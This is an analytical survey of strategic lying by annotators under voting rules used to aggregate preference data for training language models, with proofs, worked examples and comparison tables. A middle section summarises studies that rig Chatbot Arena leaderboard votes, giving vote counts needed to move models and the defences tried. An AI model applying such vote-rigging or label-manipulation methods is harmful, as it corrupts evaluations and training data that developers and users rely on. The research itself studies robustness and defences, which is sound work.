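The liar could not have done better than a tie. *Computational Social Choice* (2007), a university problem sheet, includes an exercise to prove that with three candidates no single Borda voter can replace a sole winner with another sole winner they prefer. To help their first choice overtake their second, a voter can only take one point from the second. To help their second choice overtake their third, they can only add one point to the second. They cannot help their first choice overtake their third, because they already give the first the most points and the third the fewest. A lie therefore closes the gap by at most one point, which is not enough to overtake a sole winner, who leads by at least one.

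The Borda rule looks even better in a larger electorate. With a thousand times as many annotators in each group, b leads a by 1,000 points, and a single annotator gains nothing by lying. All 1,000 annotators who rank c, a, b would have to lie just to force the tie. Under the maximal lottery, each of the 2,000 who rank b, c, a can still secure a sure gain, however small, by lying alone.

In *Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count*, Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi examined which restrictions on the allowed rankings make the Borda rule strategyproof. The answer involves a single ranking together with its cyclic shifts, such as a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. If annotators could submit only these three rankings, no available lie would increase any response's lead over one the liar likes less, so nobody could gain by lying under the Borda rule. Under the maximal lottery, an annotator who ranks b,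 c, a could still gain by reporting c, a, b. A developer who collects separate comparisons has no natural way to impose such a restriction, however.

### How many honest votes a lie is worth

Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, propose a measure that needs no assumptions about utilities or how likely each profile is. They count how many extra copies of a voter's honest ballot would guarantee that voter a result at least as good as their best lie, and they score each rule by the number needed in its worst profile.

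Under the Borda rule with m candidates, a lie is worth at most m − 2 honest votes, regardless of the number of voters. The burying example reaches this limit. One extra annotator who honestly ranks b, a, c, d would produce a tie at 15 points, and a second would make b the winner by 18 to 17, so the lie is worth two honest votes. Under any deterministic rule that selects Condorcet winners, some lie among n voters is worth at least (n − 1)/2 honest votes. Berker and colleagues also prove that no rule that treats voters alike and lets every candidate win in some profile can guarantee a limit below m − 2 for electorates of every size, so the Borda rule is the best possible by this standard.

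Their theorems cover only deterministic rules, but the same question applies to maximal lotteries. If one more honest annotator, with the ranking b, c, a, joins the 5,000 in the medical cycle, b's lead over c widens. This raises the probability of a, which the new annotator likes least, from 0.6 to about 0.60008. More honest votes with this ranking keep raising it until a's lead over b disappears, after 1,000 such votes. One more makes b the certain winner. An annotator who values a at 0 and c at least two thirds as much as b therefore gains more from one lie than from any number of extra honest votes below 1,000.

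That figure measures how badly honest votes can work in a cycle, not the effect of a lie. The lie moves less than 0.001 of probability. A measure that counts every improvement, however small, makes a rule that responds gradually look worse than it is.

### How often the Borda rule can be manipulated

A worst case may be rare, so other researchers have estimated how many profiles are vulnerable. Saari (1990), in *Susceptibility to manipulation*, defended the Borda rule on these grounds. He compared positional rules, which award a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking, and made three assumptions:

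- Every distribution of voters over the possible rankings is equally likely.
- A small fraction of voters tries to reverse the order of two candidates in the final result, and every pair is equally likely to be the target.
- The liars are equally likely to hold any ranking that puts the candidate they help above the other one, and everyone else is honest.

With three candidates, the Borda rule is the least vulnerable positional rule. The most vulnerable are plurality, which counts only first places, and anti-plurality, which counts only last places. The ratio of vulnerability between the worst and best rules is close to 1. With four candidates, the least vulnerable rule awards 2, 2, 0 and 0 points, and with five it awards 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0. These results also hold if the two targeted candidates are competing for first place.

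Saari explains the result by two opposing effects. With three candidates, a voter who misreports moves the expected result further under the Borda rule than under other positional rules, but fewer profiles are close enough to a tie for a small group to change the outcome. The second effect is stronger. He expects the Borda rule to do worse when large groups coordinate, because the size of each misreporting voter's effect then matters most.

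Saari's defence of the Borda rule depends on who is assumed to lie, since he proves that every positional rule for three candidates resists manipulation best for some mix of liars. For instance, if nobody ranks the third candidate first, plurality encourages honesty, because burying a rival in last place has no effect when only first places count. His defence therefore doesn't apply to an electorate that buries rivals, and it doesn't compare the Borda rule with any rule that selects Condorcet winners.

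Favardin, Lepelley and Serais (2002), in *Borda rule, Copeland method and strategic manipulation*, made such a comparison for three alternatives. They assumed rankings without ties, broke ties in the result alphabetically, and worked out exactly which tallies of rankings a single voter or a coalition can manipulate. For a single voter, both rules become less vulnerable as the electorate grows, but the Borda rule is always substantially more vulnerable than Copeland. A general formula for coalitions was too complex to compute, so they obtained numerical results only for small electorates, where the Borda rule was again more vulnerable. They also gave a case in which a lie works under Copeland but not under Borda. Their finding is compatible with Saari's, since the Borda rule can be the safest positional rule for three candidates and still be less safe than Copeland.

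For more than three responses and large coalitions, *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) uses a simple model in which each voter holds one common ranking with probability θ and a random one otherwise. In a very large electorate, a coalition can almost always obtain a winner that all its members prefer if θ is below a threshold, which depends on the voting rule. Above that threshold, it almost never can.

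The Borda threshold follows from a short calculation. Call the top two responses in the common ranking x and y. A share (1 − θ)/2 of the voters prefers y to x, and all of these voters can rank y first and x last. Each then gives y an advantage of m − 1 points. The equally large group of randomly drawn voters who prefer x gives it an average advantage of (m + 1)/3, and each voter with the common ranking adds one point. So y overtakes x if

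(1 − θ)(m − 2)/3 > θ, that is, if θ < (m − 2)/(m + 1).

Under the Borda rule, the threshold is 0.25 for three responses, 0.40 for four and 0.73 for ten. With ten responses, the rule therefore remains vulnerable to coalitions even when 70% of the voters share the same ranking. Under a deterministic rule that selects Condorcet winners, the threshold is never above 0.25. Above 0.25, for any third response, more than half of all voters prefer x to both that response and the coalition's candidate. These voters have no reason to join the coalition, so x still wins every majority contest.

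The model favours rules that select Condorcet winners, because cycles almost never occur in it when the electorate is large. Even so, when Durand tested it on film ratings from Netflix and election data from the organization FairVote, it predicted the order of most rules by vulnerability to manipulation well, though not the actual rates of manipulation.

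## Experiments with trained manipulators and rigged leaderboard votes

Durand's estimates in effect assume coalitions that know how everyone else will vote, but an annotator usually knows far less. In *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) measured how much a single voter with partial knowledge can gain by misreporting. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to act as that voter.

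### Networks that learn to lie

Each network received one voter's utilities for the candidates, plus one of six kinds of information about the election: each candidate's number of first places, the order of the candidates by first places, the pairwise majority margins, the order of those margins by size, only the winner of each pairwise comparison, or the winner under honest voting. It then chose a ranking to submit, while all other voters were honest. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates. Utilities came from three models. One draws them independently at random, one places voters and candidates on a plane, and one scatters the rankings around a common ranking.

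Holliday and colleagues define the profit from a ranking as the voter's gain in expected utility over voting honestly, divided by the difference in utility between the voter's favorite and least favorite candidates. A profit of 0.1 means the voter gains a tenth of that difference. They compared the networks with an ideal manipulator, who knows every voter's ranking and always submits the most profitable ranking in response.

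They tested eight voting methods. Three can pass over a Condorcet winner: plurality, Borda and instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. The other five always elect a Condorcet winner and differ when there is none:

- Black's method elects the Borda winner.
- Nanson's method repeatedly drops the candidates with below-average Borda scores.
- Minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest.
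- Split Cycle ignores the weakest majority in every cycle and elects whoever is then unbeaten.
- Stable Voting chooses among the Split Cycle winners.

Borda was highly manipulable even by networks with little information, and learning to exploit it required a smaller network than learning to exploit Stable Voting. Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable overall. In the model with positions on a plane, even the best networks could not learn to gain from misreporting under Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson. An ideal manipulator could gain substantially under instant runoff, but the networks had difficulty doing so.

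Large networks given only the direction of each majority gained by misreporting under all eight methods in the other two utility models. Adding the sizes of the margins helped little, except under Borda and Black's method. This result is relevant to maximal lotteries because, in a cycle of three responses, the direction of the cycle alone determines which comparison an annotator should falsify.

None of the eight methods is a maximal lottery or closely resembles one. They use chance only to break ties, giving each tied candidate equal probability. But the profit measure works for any lottery, so it is easy to apply by hand to the five-annotator medical cycle, in which two annotators rank a, b, c, two rank b, c, a, and one ranks c, a, b. The next table assumes that every annotator values their second choice at half. Its figures do not come from the literature.

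| Rule | Honest result | Who can profit by lying | Best profit | Average over all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | a 3/5, b 1/5, c 1/5 | both who rank b, c, a | 0.20 each | 0.08 |
| Borda | b | the one who ranks c, a, b | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Minimax or Split Cycle | a or b, by coin flip | the one who ranks c, a, b | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Instant runoff | a | both who rank b, c, a | 0.50 each | 0.20 |

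The maximal lottery does worse than Borda here. But when there is a Condorcet winner, a lone liar with these utilities cannot gain under the maximal lottery and may gain under Borda. For example, if three annotators rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a, then b wins under Borda although a is the Condorcet winner, and one of the three gains 0.25 in utility by ranking b last. How the two rules compare on average therefore depends on how common cycles are, and the networks have not been tested on this.

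The study's design also limits how far its results apply to annotators. It covers one dishonest voter in a committee-sized electorate, and each network practised on many simulated elections of the same kind it was tested on. Annotators get no such practice and seldom learn anything about the margins.

### How many votes it takes to move a leaderboard

Studies of public leaderboards test manipulation on a larger scale. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and ranks the models by them. The candidates are whole models rather than responses to one prompt, and a manipulator can vote thousands of times. The studies below ran their attacks on copies of past voting data, not on the live site, and assume that a manipulator can often tell which models are answering.

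Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated a manipulator who votes only when the target model appears. Using about 1.7 million past votes, they found that raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes. Raising the last-placed model, ranked 129th, by four places took only 381, because low-ranked models had fewer votes to outweigh. Most moves of one place took fewer than 1,000 votes, but pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125.

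These counts understate the work involved because the target appears in only about one pair in 65. The 3,127 votes required about 206,000 visits to the voting page.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, let the manipulator vote on every pair, including pairs without the target. The next table gives their results for a target that started 92nd of 129 models.

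| Pairs shown to the manipulator | Places gained by voting only on the target's pairs | Places gained by voting on every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

In this test, moving up one place took about 1,000 rigged votes at first and more later, compared with the "hundreds of" votes mentioned in the paper's abstract. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain produced by 20,000 rigged votes by at most one place. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, where the manipulator had to guess which models were answering, one version of the attack gained an average of five places and the other gained three.

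In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness to the Borda count. On a set of about 100,000 votes for 55 models, adding as many as 10,000 strategic votes raised some models by up to 20 places, and 23 models rose by more than ten. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes. The number of rigged votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the data set.

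Changes in rank can make the effect look larger than it is. Fleisig and colleagues found that models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move, since a small change in score puts them above many others. A developer training a single model cares about which responses receive high rewards, and a jump from 92nd to 82nd place has no direct counterpart in that setting.

### Why votes on other pairs matter

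In Min and colleagues' simulations, the target model rose five or six places even when it appeared in none of the 20,000 new pairs. This happened because a Bradley–Terry fit adjusts all the scores together so that each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

Suppose a leader L, a target T and a weaker model W have 100 votes on each pair. L has beaten T by 52 to 48, and both have beaten W by 60 to 40, so L has 112 wins and T has 108. A manipulator then adds seven votes for W over L.

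Suppose that L and T still had equal scores. The fit would predict 50 wins for T against L, so T's other 58 wins would imply a 58% chance of beating W. L would have the same chance against W, which predicts 62.06 wins over 107 comparisons and, with 50 wins against T, a total of 112.06. But L has only 112 wins, so its score must be slightly lower than T's. Seven votes have put T in first place, although none of them involved T and L still beats T directly.

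Min and colleagues argue informally that every such vote also changes the target's own score, which is usually but not always true. When the new votes raise one opponent's score and lower another's, the target's score moves by a weighted average of the two changes, which can be zero. The target can still gain a place because its rival has fallen.

The seven votes don't change the maximal lottery, because L still beats both other models. The manipulator needs 21 votes to reverse the majority between L and W and create a cycle. The lottery calculated from the raw margins then gives T a probability of 4%, which rises to 45% with 40 added votes. Votes on pairs that don't include the target can therefore help it under the maximal lottery too, but in this example they have no effect until they reverse a majority.

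### What the defences achieve

Huang and colleagues estimate that attacking a leaderboard with no defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it for learning to recognize the target model. Login requirements, limits on votes per account and checks for bots raise this cost. Rejecting repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per action. Chatbot Arena already had some defences and was adding others, and it told the researchers that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

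Statistical tests for suspicious voters are less dependable. Huang and colleagues could detect manipulators who voted at random on pairs without the target, but not those who voted on such pairs as the public ranking would predict. Publishing slightly falsified scores made the second group detectable too, but it also made the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else.

Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradict past win rates. With the strictest version of this filter, 20,000 rigged votes raised a model six or seven places instead of about ten. The filter also discards honest votes for an underdog. This is a serious drawback for preference training, because a minority's honest labels look just like the votes the filter removes.

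Fleisig and colleagues changed the scoring rule instead, giving more weight to wins by models that do well overall. They tested the new rule against another attack, in which someone enters copies of an existing model to help the target. The largest possible gain fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81. They did not test the rule against false votes.

### Do maximal lotteries avoid some manipulation?

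In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) recommend maximal lotteries for comparing AI systems and credit them with avoiding some strategic manipulation. They base this claim on Brandt's survey rather than on an experiment with lying voters. In many of their applications the voters are tasks, such as video games, which have no preferences to misreport. The people with a motive to manipulate are those who choose the tasks or enter the systems.

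Exact copies of an entry do not affect maximal lotteries, but they can distort Elo, a rating system closely related to Bradley–Terry. Lanctot and colleagues describe three systems, where A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A beats C only 63% of the time. The copying attack that Fleisig and colleagues tested would therefore not work against maximal lotteries if the copies were exact.

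Maximal lotteries resist the burying of a Condorcet winner better than Borda does. But in simulations by Brandl and colleagues, in nearly every case where majority preferences formed a cycle, at least one voter could be sure to gain by lying alone.

### Nash-style training and false labels

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that used Nash-style training to train a language model on labels from annotators who misreport strategically, though two experiments come close.

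*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* tests misreporting in film recommendations, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Each of 50 runs drew 100,000 comparisons from these rankings. Everyone with the same favourite film formed a group, and one group misreported at a time. The average gain from misreporting, measured in the probability of the policy's choices, was 0.0611 under standard RLHF and 0.0124 under Nash learning.

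Nash learning thus reduced the average gain by about four fifths, which fits its resistance to burying. But the main text does not specify which false rankings the groups submitted, and a lie that works well against Borda may work poorly against a maximal lottery. An average over groups can also hide a large gain by one group. Finally, the paper tested manipulation only on a policy that was a table of 20 probabilities. It also fine-tunes a language model, but for that model it measures only win rates and how well the model represents each group.

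The second experiment does train language models, but its annotators do not lie. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, train a policy to do well against the worst preference data within a set distance of the data they have, and compare it with ordinary Nash training. On a summarization task, judges not used in training preferred the robust policy's summaries in five of six comparisons, and the sixth was a statistical tie. In a test with film reviews and three simulated groups of annotators, the robust policy did better under more than three quarters of the changes in the groups' weights.

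Ahmed and colleagues also built small games with three responses in which a beats b narrowly, b beats c clearly and c beats a clearly. If the majorities are 53%, 80% and 80%, the Nash policy without a KL penalty gives a and b about 48% each and c about 5%. If slightly more than 3% of all annotators switch from preferring a to preferring b, then b becomes the Condorcet winner and its probability rises to 100%.

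That change is easy to cause, but hardly any annotator would want to cause it by lying. Only people who honestly prefer a to b can switch, and the new result is worse for most of them. Those who benefit rank a, b, c and place b's value more than about 91% of the way from c's to a's. Training against the worst possible data therefore guards against errors and changes in who the annotators are, but much of that protection may be against lies that hardly anyone has a reason to tell.

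## Whether another lottery rule resists lying better

Robust training keeps the maximal lottery as its target and guards against errors in the data. A developer who worries about lying could instead change the voting rule. Random dictatorship, which picks an annotator at random and returns their favourite response, removes every reason for a lone annotator to lie, but it often fails to choose responses that a majority prefers. Another rule returns the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all responses. This rule protects well against lying when there are three responses, but much less well when there are four.

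### Drawing one annotator at random

Suppose 1,000 annotators each submit a ranking, and the model's answer is the top entry of one ranking drawn at random. An annotator who puts anything but their true favourite first replaces a 1/1,000 chance of getting that favourite with the same chance of getting something worse, so they lose by lying whatever the others report.

An annotator also gains by taking part, unless the model was already certain to return their favourite response. When one annotator joins n others, the old lottery keeps a weight of n/(n + 1), and the remaining weight goes to the newcomer's favourite.

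Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that hardly any other rule does as well. A rule is strongly strategyproof only if it is a random mixture of rules that each either give one voter all the influence or let only two fixed alternatives win. When there are at least three alternatives, only random dictatorships are strongly strategyproof and also give no probability to any alternative that everyone ranks below some other one. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein. Voters' chances of being drawn may differ, but they must be equal if the rule treats voters alike.

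One step in the proof shows why maximal lotteries are not strongly strategyproof. Under a strongly strategyproof rule, swapping two neighbouring responses in one ranking can shift probability only between those two, and only toward the one that moves up. If the swap changed the probability of a third response, an annotator with some utility function would gain by making the swap or reversing it. Under maximal lotteries, swapping b and c in one ranking of the medical cycle changed the probability of a from 3/5 to 1/3.

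### What random dictatorship costs

Brandt and colleagues illustrate the cost with five annotators.

| Number of annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a | b | c |
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 1 | c | a | b |

A majority ranks *a* first and nobody ranks it last, but random dictatorship returns it with probability only 3/5. Always returning *a* would be a PC gain for the first three annotators and a PC tie for the other two, who would give up equal chances of a better and a worse outcome. All five would also gain expected utility if the last two value *a* more than half as much as their favourite, with their last choice valued at 0.

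The loss grows when annotators disagree about the best response and agree on a compromise. In the earlier example with 1,000 annotators, where 450 rank a first, 450 rank c first and 100 rank b first, the maximal lottery always returns the compromise b if everyone is honest. Random dictatorship returns b 10% of the time and each extreme answer 45% of the time. Even if all 450 supporters of a buried b under the maximal lottery, b would still get 10%, the same as under random dictatorship with honest voting.

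Random dictatorship also lets a lone extremist determine some of the answers. If 999 annotators rank a dangerous answer last and one ranks it first, the model gives that answer once in every 1,000 draws on average, even though no one lied. By a 2002 theorem of Jean-Pierre Benoît, every strongly strategyproof rule can return an alternative that all voters but one rank last.

Random dictatorship also does not fully protect against lying by groups. In an example not taken from the literature, three annotators rank the options a, d, b, c; b, d, c, a; and c, d, a, b. If they report honestly, a, b and c each have a one-in-three chance. If all three name d as their favourite, the model returns d, so each annotator gives up a one-in-three chance of their first choice and is certain to get their second. This is a PC gain for all three, although each could do better still by breaking the agreement.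 The maximal lottery would return d without any agreement, because d is the Condorcet winner. Under random dictatorship, no coalition can make a sure gain for all its members. Each member's favourite would have to keep its share, and the coalition's ballots already go entirely to those favourites.

To use random dictatorship, a developer also needs to know each annotator's favourite among all the responses, which a handful of pairwise comparisons may not reveal. The developer cannot compute the result from majority margins, because adding two annotators with opposite rankings can change the result without changing any margin.

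### Drawing a pair of responses at random

Gibbard's theorem also allows rules that draw two responses at random and choose only between them. If a majority vote decides between the two, a Condorcet winner wins whenever it is drawn, which happens with probability 2/m with m responses. In the profile with five annotators, response a would win with probability 2/3, slightly more than under random dictatorship. With 12 responses, a Condorcet winner would win with probability only 1/6. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) proves that no strongly strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability above 2/m.

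Alternatively, one randomly drawn annotator can decide between the two responses. Each response's probability is then proportional to its Borda score, and Brandt notes that this randomized Borda rule is also strongly strategyproof. It suits preference data well because, if every annotator has answered every pair, it amounts to picking one recorded comparison at random and returning the preferred response. An annotator's answer about b and c then affects only the choice between b and c, so annotators gain nothing by burying a rival. But in the five-annotator profile the rule returns a with probability only 8/15. It can also return any response that at least one annotator prefers to some other, even when everyone agrees that better ones are available.

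### The Condorcet winner or an even draw

Potthoff's rule of 1970 avoids this problem whenever there is a Condorcet winner, and otherwise draws evenly among all responses. With three responses and no majority ties, it is the same as the majority-only lottery, so a lone liar cannot make a PC gain.

With ties, an even draw can select a response that every annotator ranks last. If one annotator ranks a, b, c and another ranks b, a, c, it returns c a third of the time. Brandt and colleagues fix this for three responses. When there is no Condorcet winner, their rule checks how many responses are unbeaten. If exactly two are, it gives each of them 1/2. If only one is, it gives that response 3/5 and the others 1/5 each. Otherwise, it gives each response 1/3. They prove that this is the only PC-strategyproof and PC-efficient rule for three responses that treats all annotators alike, treats all responses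 alike, and ignores pairs of annotators with opposite rankings.

With four responses, Potthoff's rule no longer protects against PC gains, and it protects a Condorcet winner less well than the maximal lottery does. In the earlier coalition example with five annotators, the Condorcet winner x beats each of y, z and w by three votes to two. If the annotator who ranks y, z, x, w lies alone by moving x below w, then w beats x and there is no Condorcet winner. Potthoff's rule then draws evenly from the four responses, which gives this annotator a one-in-two chance of something better than x and a one-in-four chance of something worse. Under the maximal lottery, the same lie produces probabilities of 1/3 each on x, z and w, which is only a PC tie with x.

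The even draw also performs worse as the number of responses grows. Suppose three of 12 responses form a majority cycle and every annotator ranks the other nine below them. The even draw then returns one of those nine 75% of the time, while a maximal lottery never does.

Participation fails in a similar way. Suppose one annotator ranks x, y, z, w and another ranks w, x, y, z. Since x and w tie, there is no Condorcet winner and each response gets probability 1/4. If a third annotator with the ranking y, z, x, w joins, x beats w by two votes to one and becomes the Condorcet winner. If the third annotator abstains, they have a 1/2 chance of a response they prefer to x and a 1/4 chance of one they like less, so abstaining is a PC gain. It also raises their expected utility whenever x is worth at most half as much to them as y, with the utility of w set to 0.

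With three responses, abstaining never brings a PC gain under this rule, but it can raise expected utility. Suppose one annotator ranks the responses x, y, z and another ranks them z, x, y. If a third annotator who ranks them y, x, z joins, the outcome changes from an even draw to x for certain. The third annotator loses by joining if their utility for x is below the midpoint of their utilities for y and z. Abstaining can never bring a sure gain.

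### Why selecting Condorcet winners invites PC gains

Changing how the rule handles cycles cannot stop a single voter from making PC gains by lying when there are at least four alternatives and an odd number of voters, five or more. This follows from the impossibility theorem by Brandt and colleagues mentioned earlier. The question is open in general for even numbers of voters, but the theorem also holds for even numbers from ten up if copying every voter the same number of times leaves the result unchanged.

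The proof compares two profiles that differ only in the second annotator's ranking.

| Annotator | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, d, c | a, b, d, c |
| 2 | d, b, a, c | b, d, a, c |
| 3 | a, d, c, b | a, d, c, b |
| 4 | c, d, b, a | c, d, b, a |
| 5 | c, b, a, d | c, b, a, d |

Neither profile has a Condorcet winner. Assume that a rule selects Condorcet winners and never allows a PC gain, and let p be the lottery it returns for profile 1. Three possible lies restrict p:

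- Annotator 3 may truly rank a, b, c, d. Then b was the Condorcet winner, and the lie brings no PC gain only if p(a) ≤ p(c) + p(d).
- Annotator 4 may truly rank c, d, a, b. Then a was the Condorcet winner, and p(c) + p(d) ≤ p(b).
- Annotator 3 may be honest and consider reporting d, a, c, b, which would make d the Condorcet winner. This brings no PC gain only if p(b) + p(c) ≤ p(a).

Together these give p(b) + p(c) ≤ p(a) ≤ p(c) + p(d) ≤ p(b). Since p(b) + p(c) ≤ p(b), p(c) must be 0. The chain then reduces to p(b) ≤ p(a) ≤ p(d) ≤ p(b), so the other three probabilities are equal, at 1/3 each.

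For profile 2, let q be the lottery:

- Annotator 4 may truly rank c, d, a, b. Then a was the Condorcet winner, and q(c) + q(d) ≤ q(b).
- Annotator 2 may truly rank b, c, d, a. Then c was the Condorcet winner, and q(b) ≤ q(a) + q(d).
- Annotator 5 may be honest and consider reporting b, c, a, d, which would make b the Condorcet winner. So q(a) + q(d) ≤ q(c).

By the same reasoning, q(d) is 0 and a, b and c get 1/3 each.

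Now suppose profile 2 contains the true rankings. Annotator 2 ranks b, d, a, c and faces an even draw among a, b and c. By reporting d, b, a, c, they produce profile 1, where the draw is among a, b and d. This replaces their last choice with their second, which is a sure gain and therefore a PC gain, contradicting the assumption. Adding pairs of annotators with opposite rankings extends the argument to any larger odd number of annotators.

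Maximal lotteries return exactly these two lotteries, so they pass the six intermediate tests and fail only at the last step. Potthoff's rule returns an even draw over all four responses in both profiles, so annotator 2's lie changes nothing. But annotator 3 in profile 1 can make a PC gain by reporting d, a, c, b, which makes the rule return d for certain. Annotator 3 prefers d to the response from the even draw half of the time and prefers the drawn response only a quarter of the time.

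Maximal lotteries do satisfy the weak form of PC-strategyproofness that those six steps use, which Brandt and colleagues call weak PC1-strategyproofness. It rules out PC gains from any lie where either the honest or the false reports make one response certain. It combines two facts from earlier sections, that a lone annotator cannot make a PC gain by dislodging a Condorcet winner or by creating one. When several maximal lotteries exist, the property holds only if the rule does not choose one that makes a response certain.

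Brandt's survey lists an even weaker guarantee for rankings without ties. Under maximal lotteries, no group can lie to get a lottery where, for every member, each possible response is at least as good as every possible response under honesty, and some are better. The Borda rule lacks even this guarantee, since a liar can use burying to replace one sure winner with another they prefer.

### Efficiency is enough to cause the problem

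Dropping the requirement to select Condorcet winners would not solve the problem unless the developer also gave up PC-efficiency. Brandt and colleagues' second impossibility theorem covers every rule that treats all voters equally, treats all alternatives equally, and always returns a PC-efficient lottery. With four or more alternatives and three, five, or at least seven voters, any such rule lets some voter make a PC gain by lying.

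For an even number of voters, at least eight, the proof starts with one voter who ranks a, b, c and one who ranks a, c, b. The rest split equally between b, a, c and c, a, b, and all voters rank any other alternatives below these three. Since b and c are in symmetrical positions, they must get equal probability, and the only PC-efficient result is then to choose a with certainty. By changing the rankings one voter at a time, Brandt and colleagues show that a PC-strategyproof rule must choose any alternative that more than half of the voters rank first. A separate argument proves that no rule can meet this requirement and be both PC-efficient and PC-strategyproof.

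The theorem does not rule out random dictatorship because that rule is not PC-efficient, as the five-annotator profile illustrates. Brandt and colleagues consider random dictatorship the most attractive known rule for a designer who cares most about incentives, and the maximal lottery the most attractive for one who cares most about efficiency. No rule can combine the advantages of both when voters judge lotteries by PC.

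### Rules that prevent only sure gains

Weak strategyproofness is easier to satisfy because it forbids only lies that bring a sure gain. Potthoff's rule satisfies it for any number of responses. A liar can surely improve on an even draw only by making their favourite the Condorcet winner, but their honest ranking already supports it in every contest. An even draw is a sure improvement on a Condorcet winner only if the liar honestly ranks that winner last, and then they cannot weaken it further.

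Brandt and Lederer found a large family of rules with the same property. Each rule gives every response a score and draws responses in proportion to their scores. Swapping two neighbours in one ranking must leave all other scores alone and must not lower the score of the response that moves up. If the swap lowers the score of the response that moves down, it must also raise the other one's. A lie can then never raise the favourite's score or lower the last choice's. When all scores are positive and finite, there are three cases:

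- If the lie raises the total score, the favourite's share falls.
- If the lie lowers the total, the last choice's share rises.
- If the total stays the same, the highest-ranked response whose score changes must lose probability.

None of these allows a sure gain. The maximal lottery is built differently, because in a cycle of three the weight of a is the margin between b and c, so swapping b and c changes a's weight.

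A suitable score is the number of majority contests a response wins, raised to a power k. In the example with 12 responses, each of the three good ones wins ten contests. If all annotators rank the nine bad ones in the same order, those win between zero and eight. With k = 10, the bad responses together get less than 5% of the probability, compared with 75% under an even draw. The designer can also give a Condorcet winner an infinite score, so that the rule always returns it. This rule comes close to the maximal lottery's advantages without its sure gains from lying, though annotators who know their own utilities may still gain by lying.

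Brandt and Lederer conjecture that no weakly strategyproof rule both selects Condorcet winners and always excludes responses that every annotator ranks below the same alternative. They prove this for rules that draw evenly from a set of responses, when there are at least five responses and the number of annotators is odd and at least five.

These positive results also depend on rankings without ties, but many annotation forms let people declare two responses equally good. Suppose two annotators rank a, b, c, one ranks c, a, b, and a fourth likes b best and is indifferent between a and c. Under Potthoff's rule, a wins as the Condorcet winner. If the fourth annotator claims to prefer c to a, then a and c tie and the rule draws evenly from all three responses. This gives b a 1/3 chance, so the annotator is sure to gain. Brandt's survey reports that when ties are allowed, every rule that selects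 Condorcet winners gives somebody a sure gain from lying in some profile, provided there are at least three responses and at least three times as many annotators as responses.

### Rules that are safe for certain utilities

A designer can require strategyproofness for only some annotators, without weakening what counts as a gain. In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Patrick Lederer requires only that nobody with utilities from a chosen set can gain by lying.

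One of his rules returns a response for certain if all but at most k annotators rank it first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship. With k = 2, it would return response a for certain in the five-annotator profile. An annotator may be tempted to lie when their second choice is one vote short of the threshold, because ranking it first would make it certain. If they value their favourite at 1 and their last choice at 0, they gain nothing by lying as long as they value their second choice at no more than 1/(k + 1), which is 1/3 for k = 2. For a bare majority of 1,000 annotators to decide, k would have to be 499, and the limit would fall to 0.002.

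Another rule avoids this dependence on the number of annotators. It returns any response that more than half of them rank first, and otherwise draws evenly among the responses that anyone ranks first. With three responses, annotators who value their second choice at no more than 1/2 can't gain by lying. But if 500 annotators rank a first, 499 rank b first and one ranks c first, the rule gives each response a probability of 1/3. It would therefore be a poor choice for a developer who expects even one eccentric annotator.

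Potthoff's rule is strategyproof for a much narrower group: with three responses, annotators who value their second choice at exactly the midpoint between the other two. When there are no majority ties, it is the only rule that selects Condorcet winners and is strategyproof for these annotators. With four or more responses, as described earlier, any rule that selects Condorcet winners lets some annotator gain by lying, whatever common utilities the annotators have.

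The most discouraging result concerns annotators who find their top two responses almost equally good. Suppose some annotators may value their first choice at 1, their second at 0.96 and their third at 0. If a rule gives these annotators no incentive to lie and never selects a response that everyone ranks below another, it cannot guarantee a response a probability of selection more than 10 percentage points above the share of annotators who rank it first. Random dictatorship already selects each response with probability equal to that share. Sampled answers to the same prompt are often similar, so such annotators are probably common in preference data.

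### Four rules compared

Unless otherwise noted, the table covers rankings without ties and three or more responses. Borda picks at random among tied winners. "Yes" means that the rule has the property in every profile. The participation entries for Potthoff's rule are based on the arguments above.

| Property | Maximal lottery | Random dictatorship | Condorcet winner or even draw | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
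| Strong strategyproofness | no | yes | no | no |
| PC-strategyproofness | no | yes | only with three responses | no |
| No PC gain from lying if the honest or the false result is certain | yes | yes | only with three responses | no |
| Weak strategyproofness (no sure gain) | no | yes | yes | no |
| Strong participation | no | yes | no | yes |
| PC-participation | yes | yes | only with three responses | yes |
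| Weak participation (no sure gain) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
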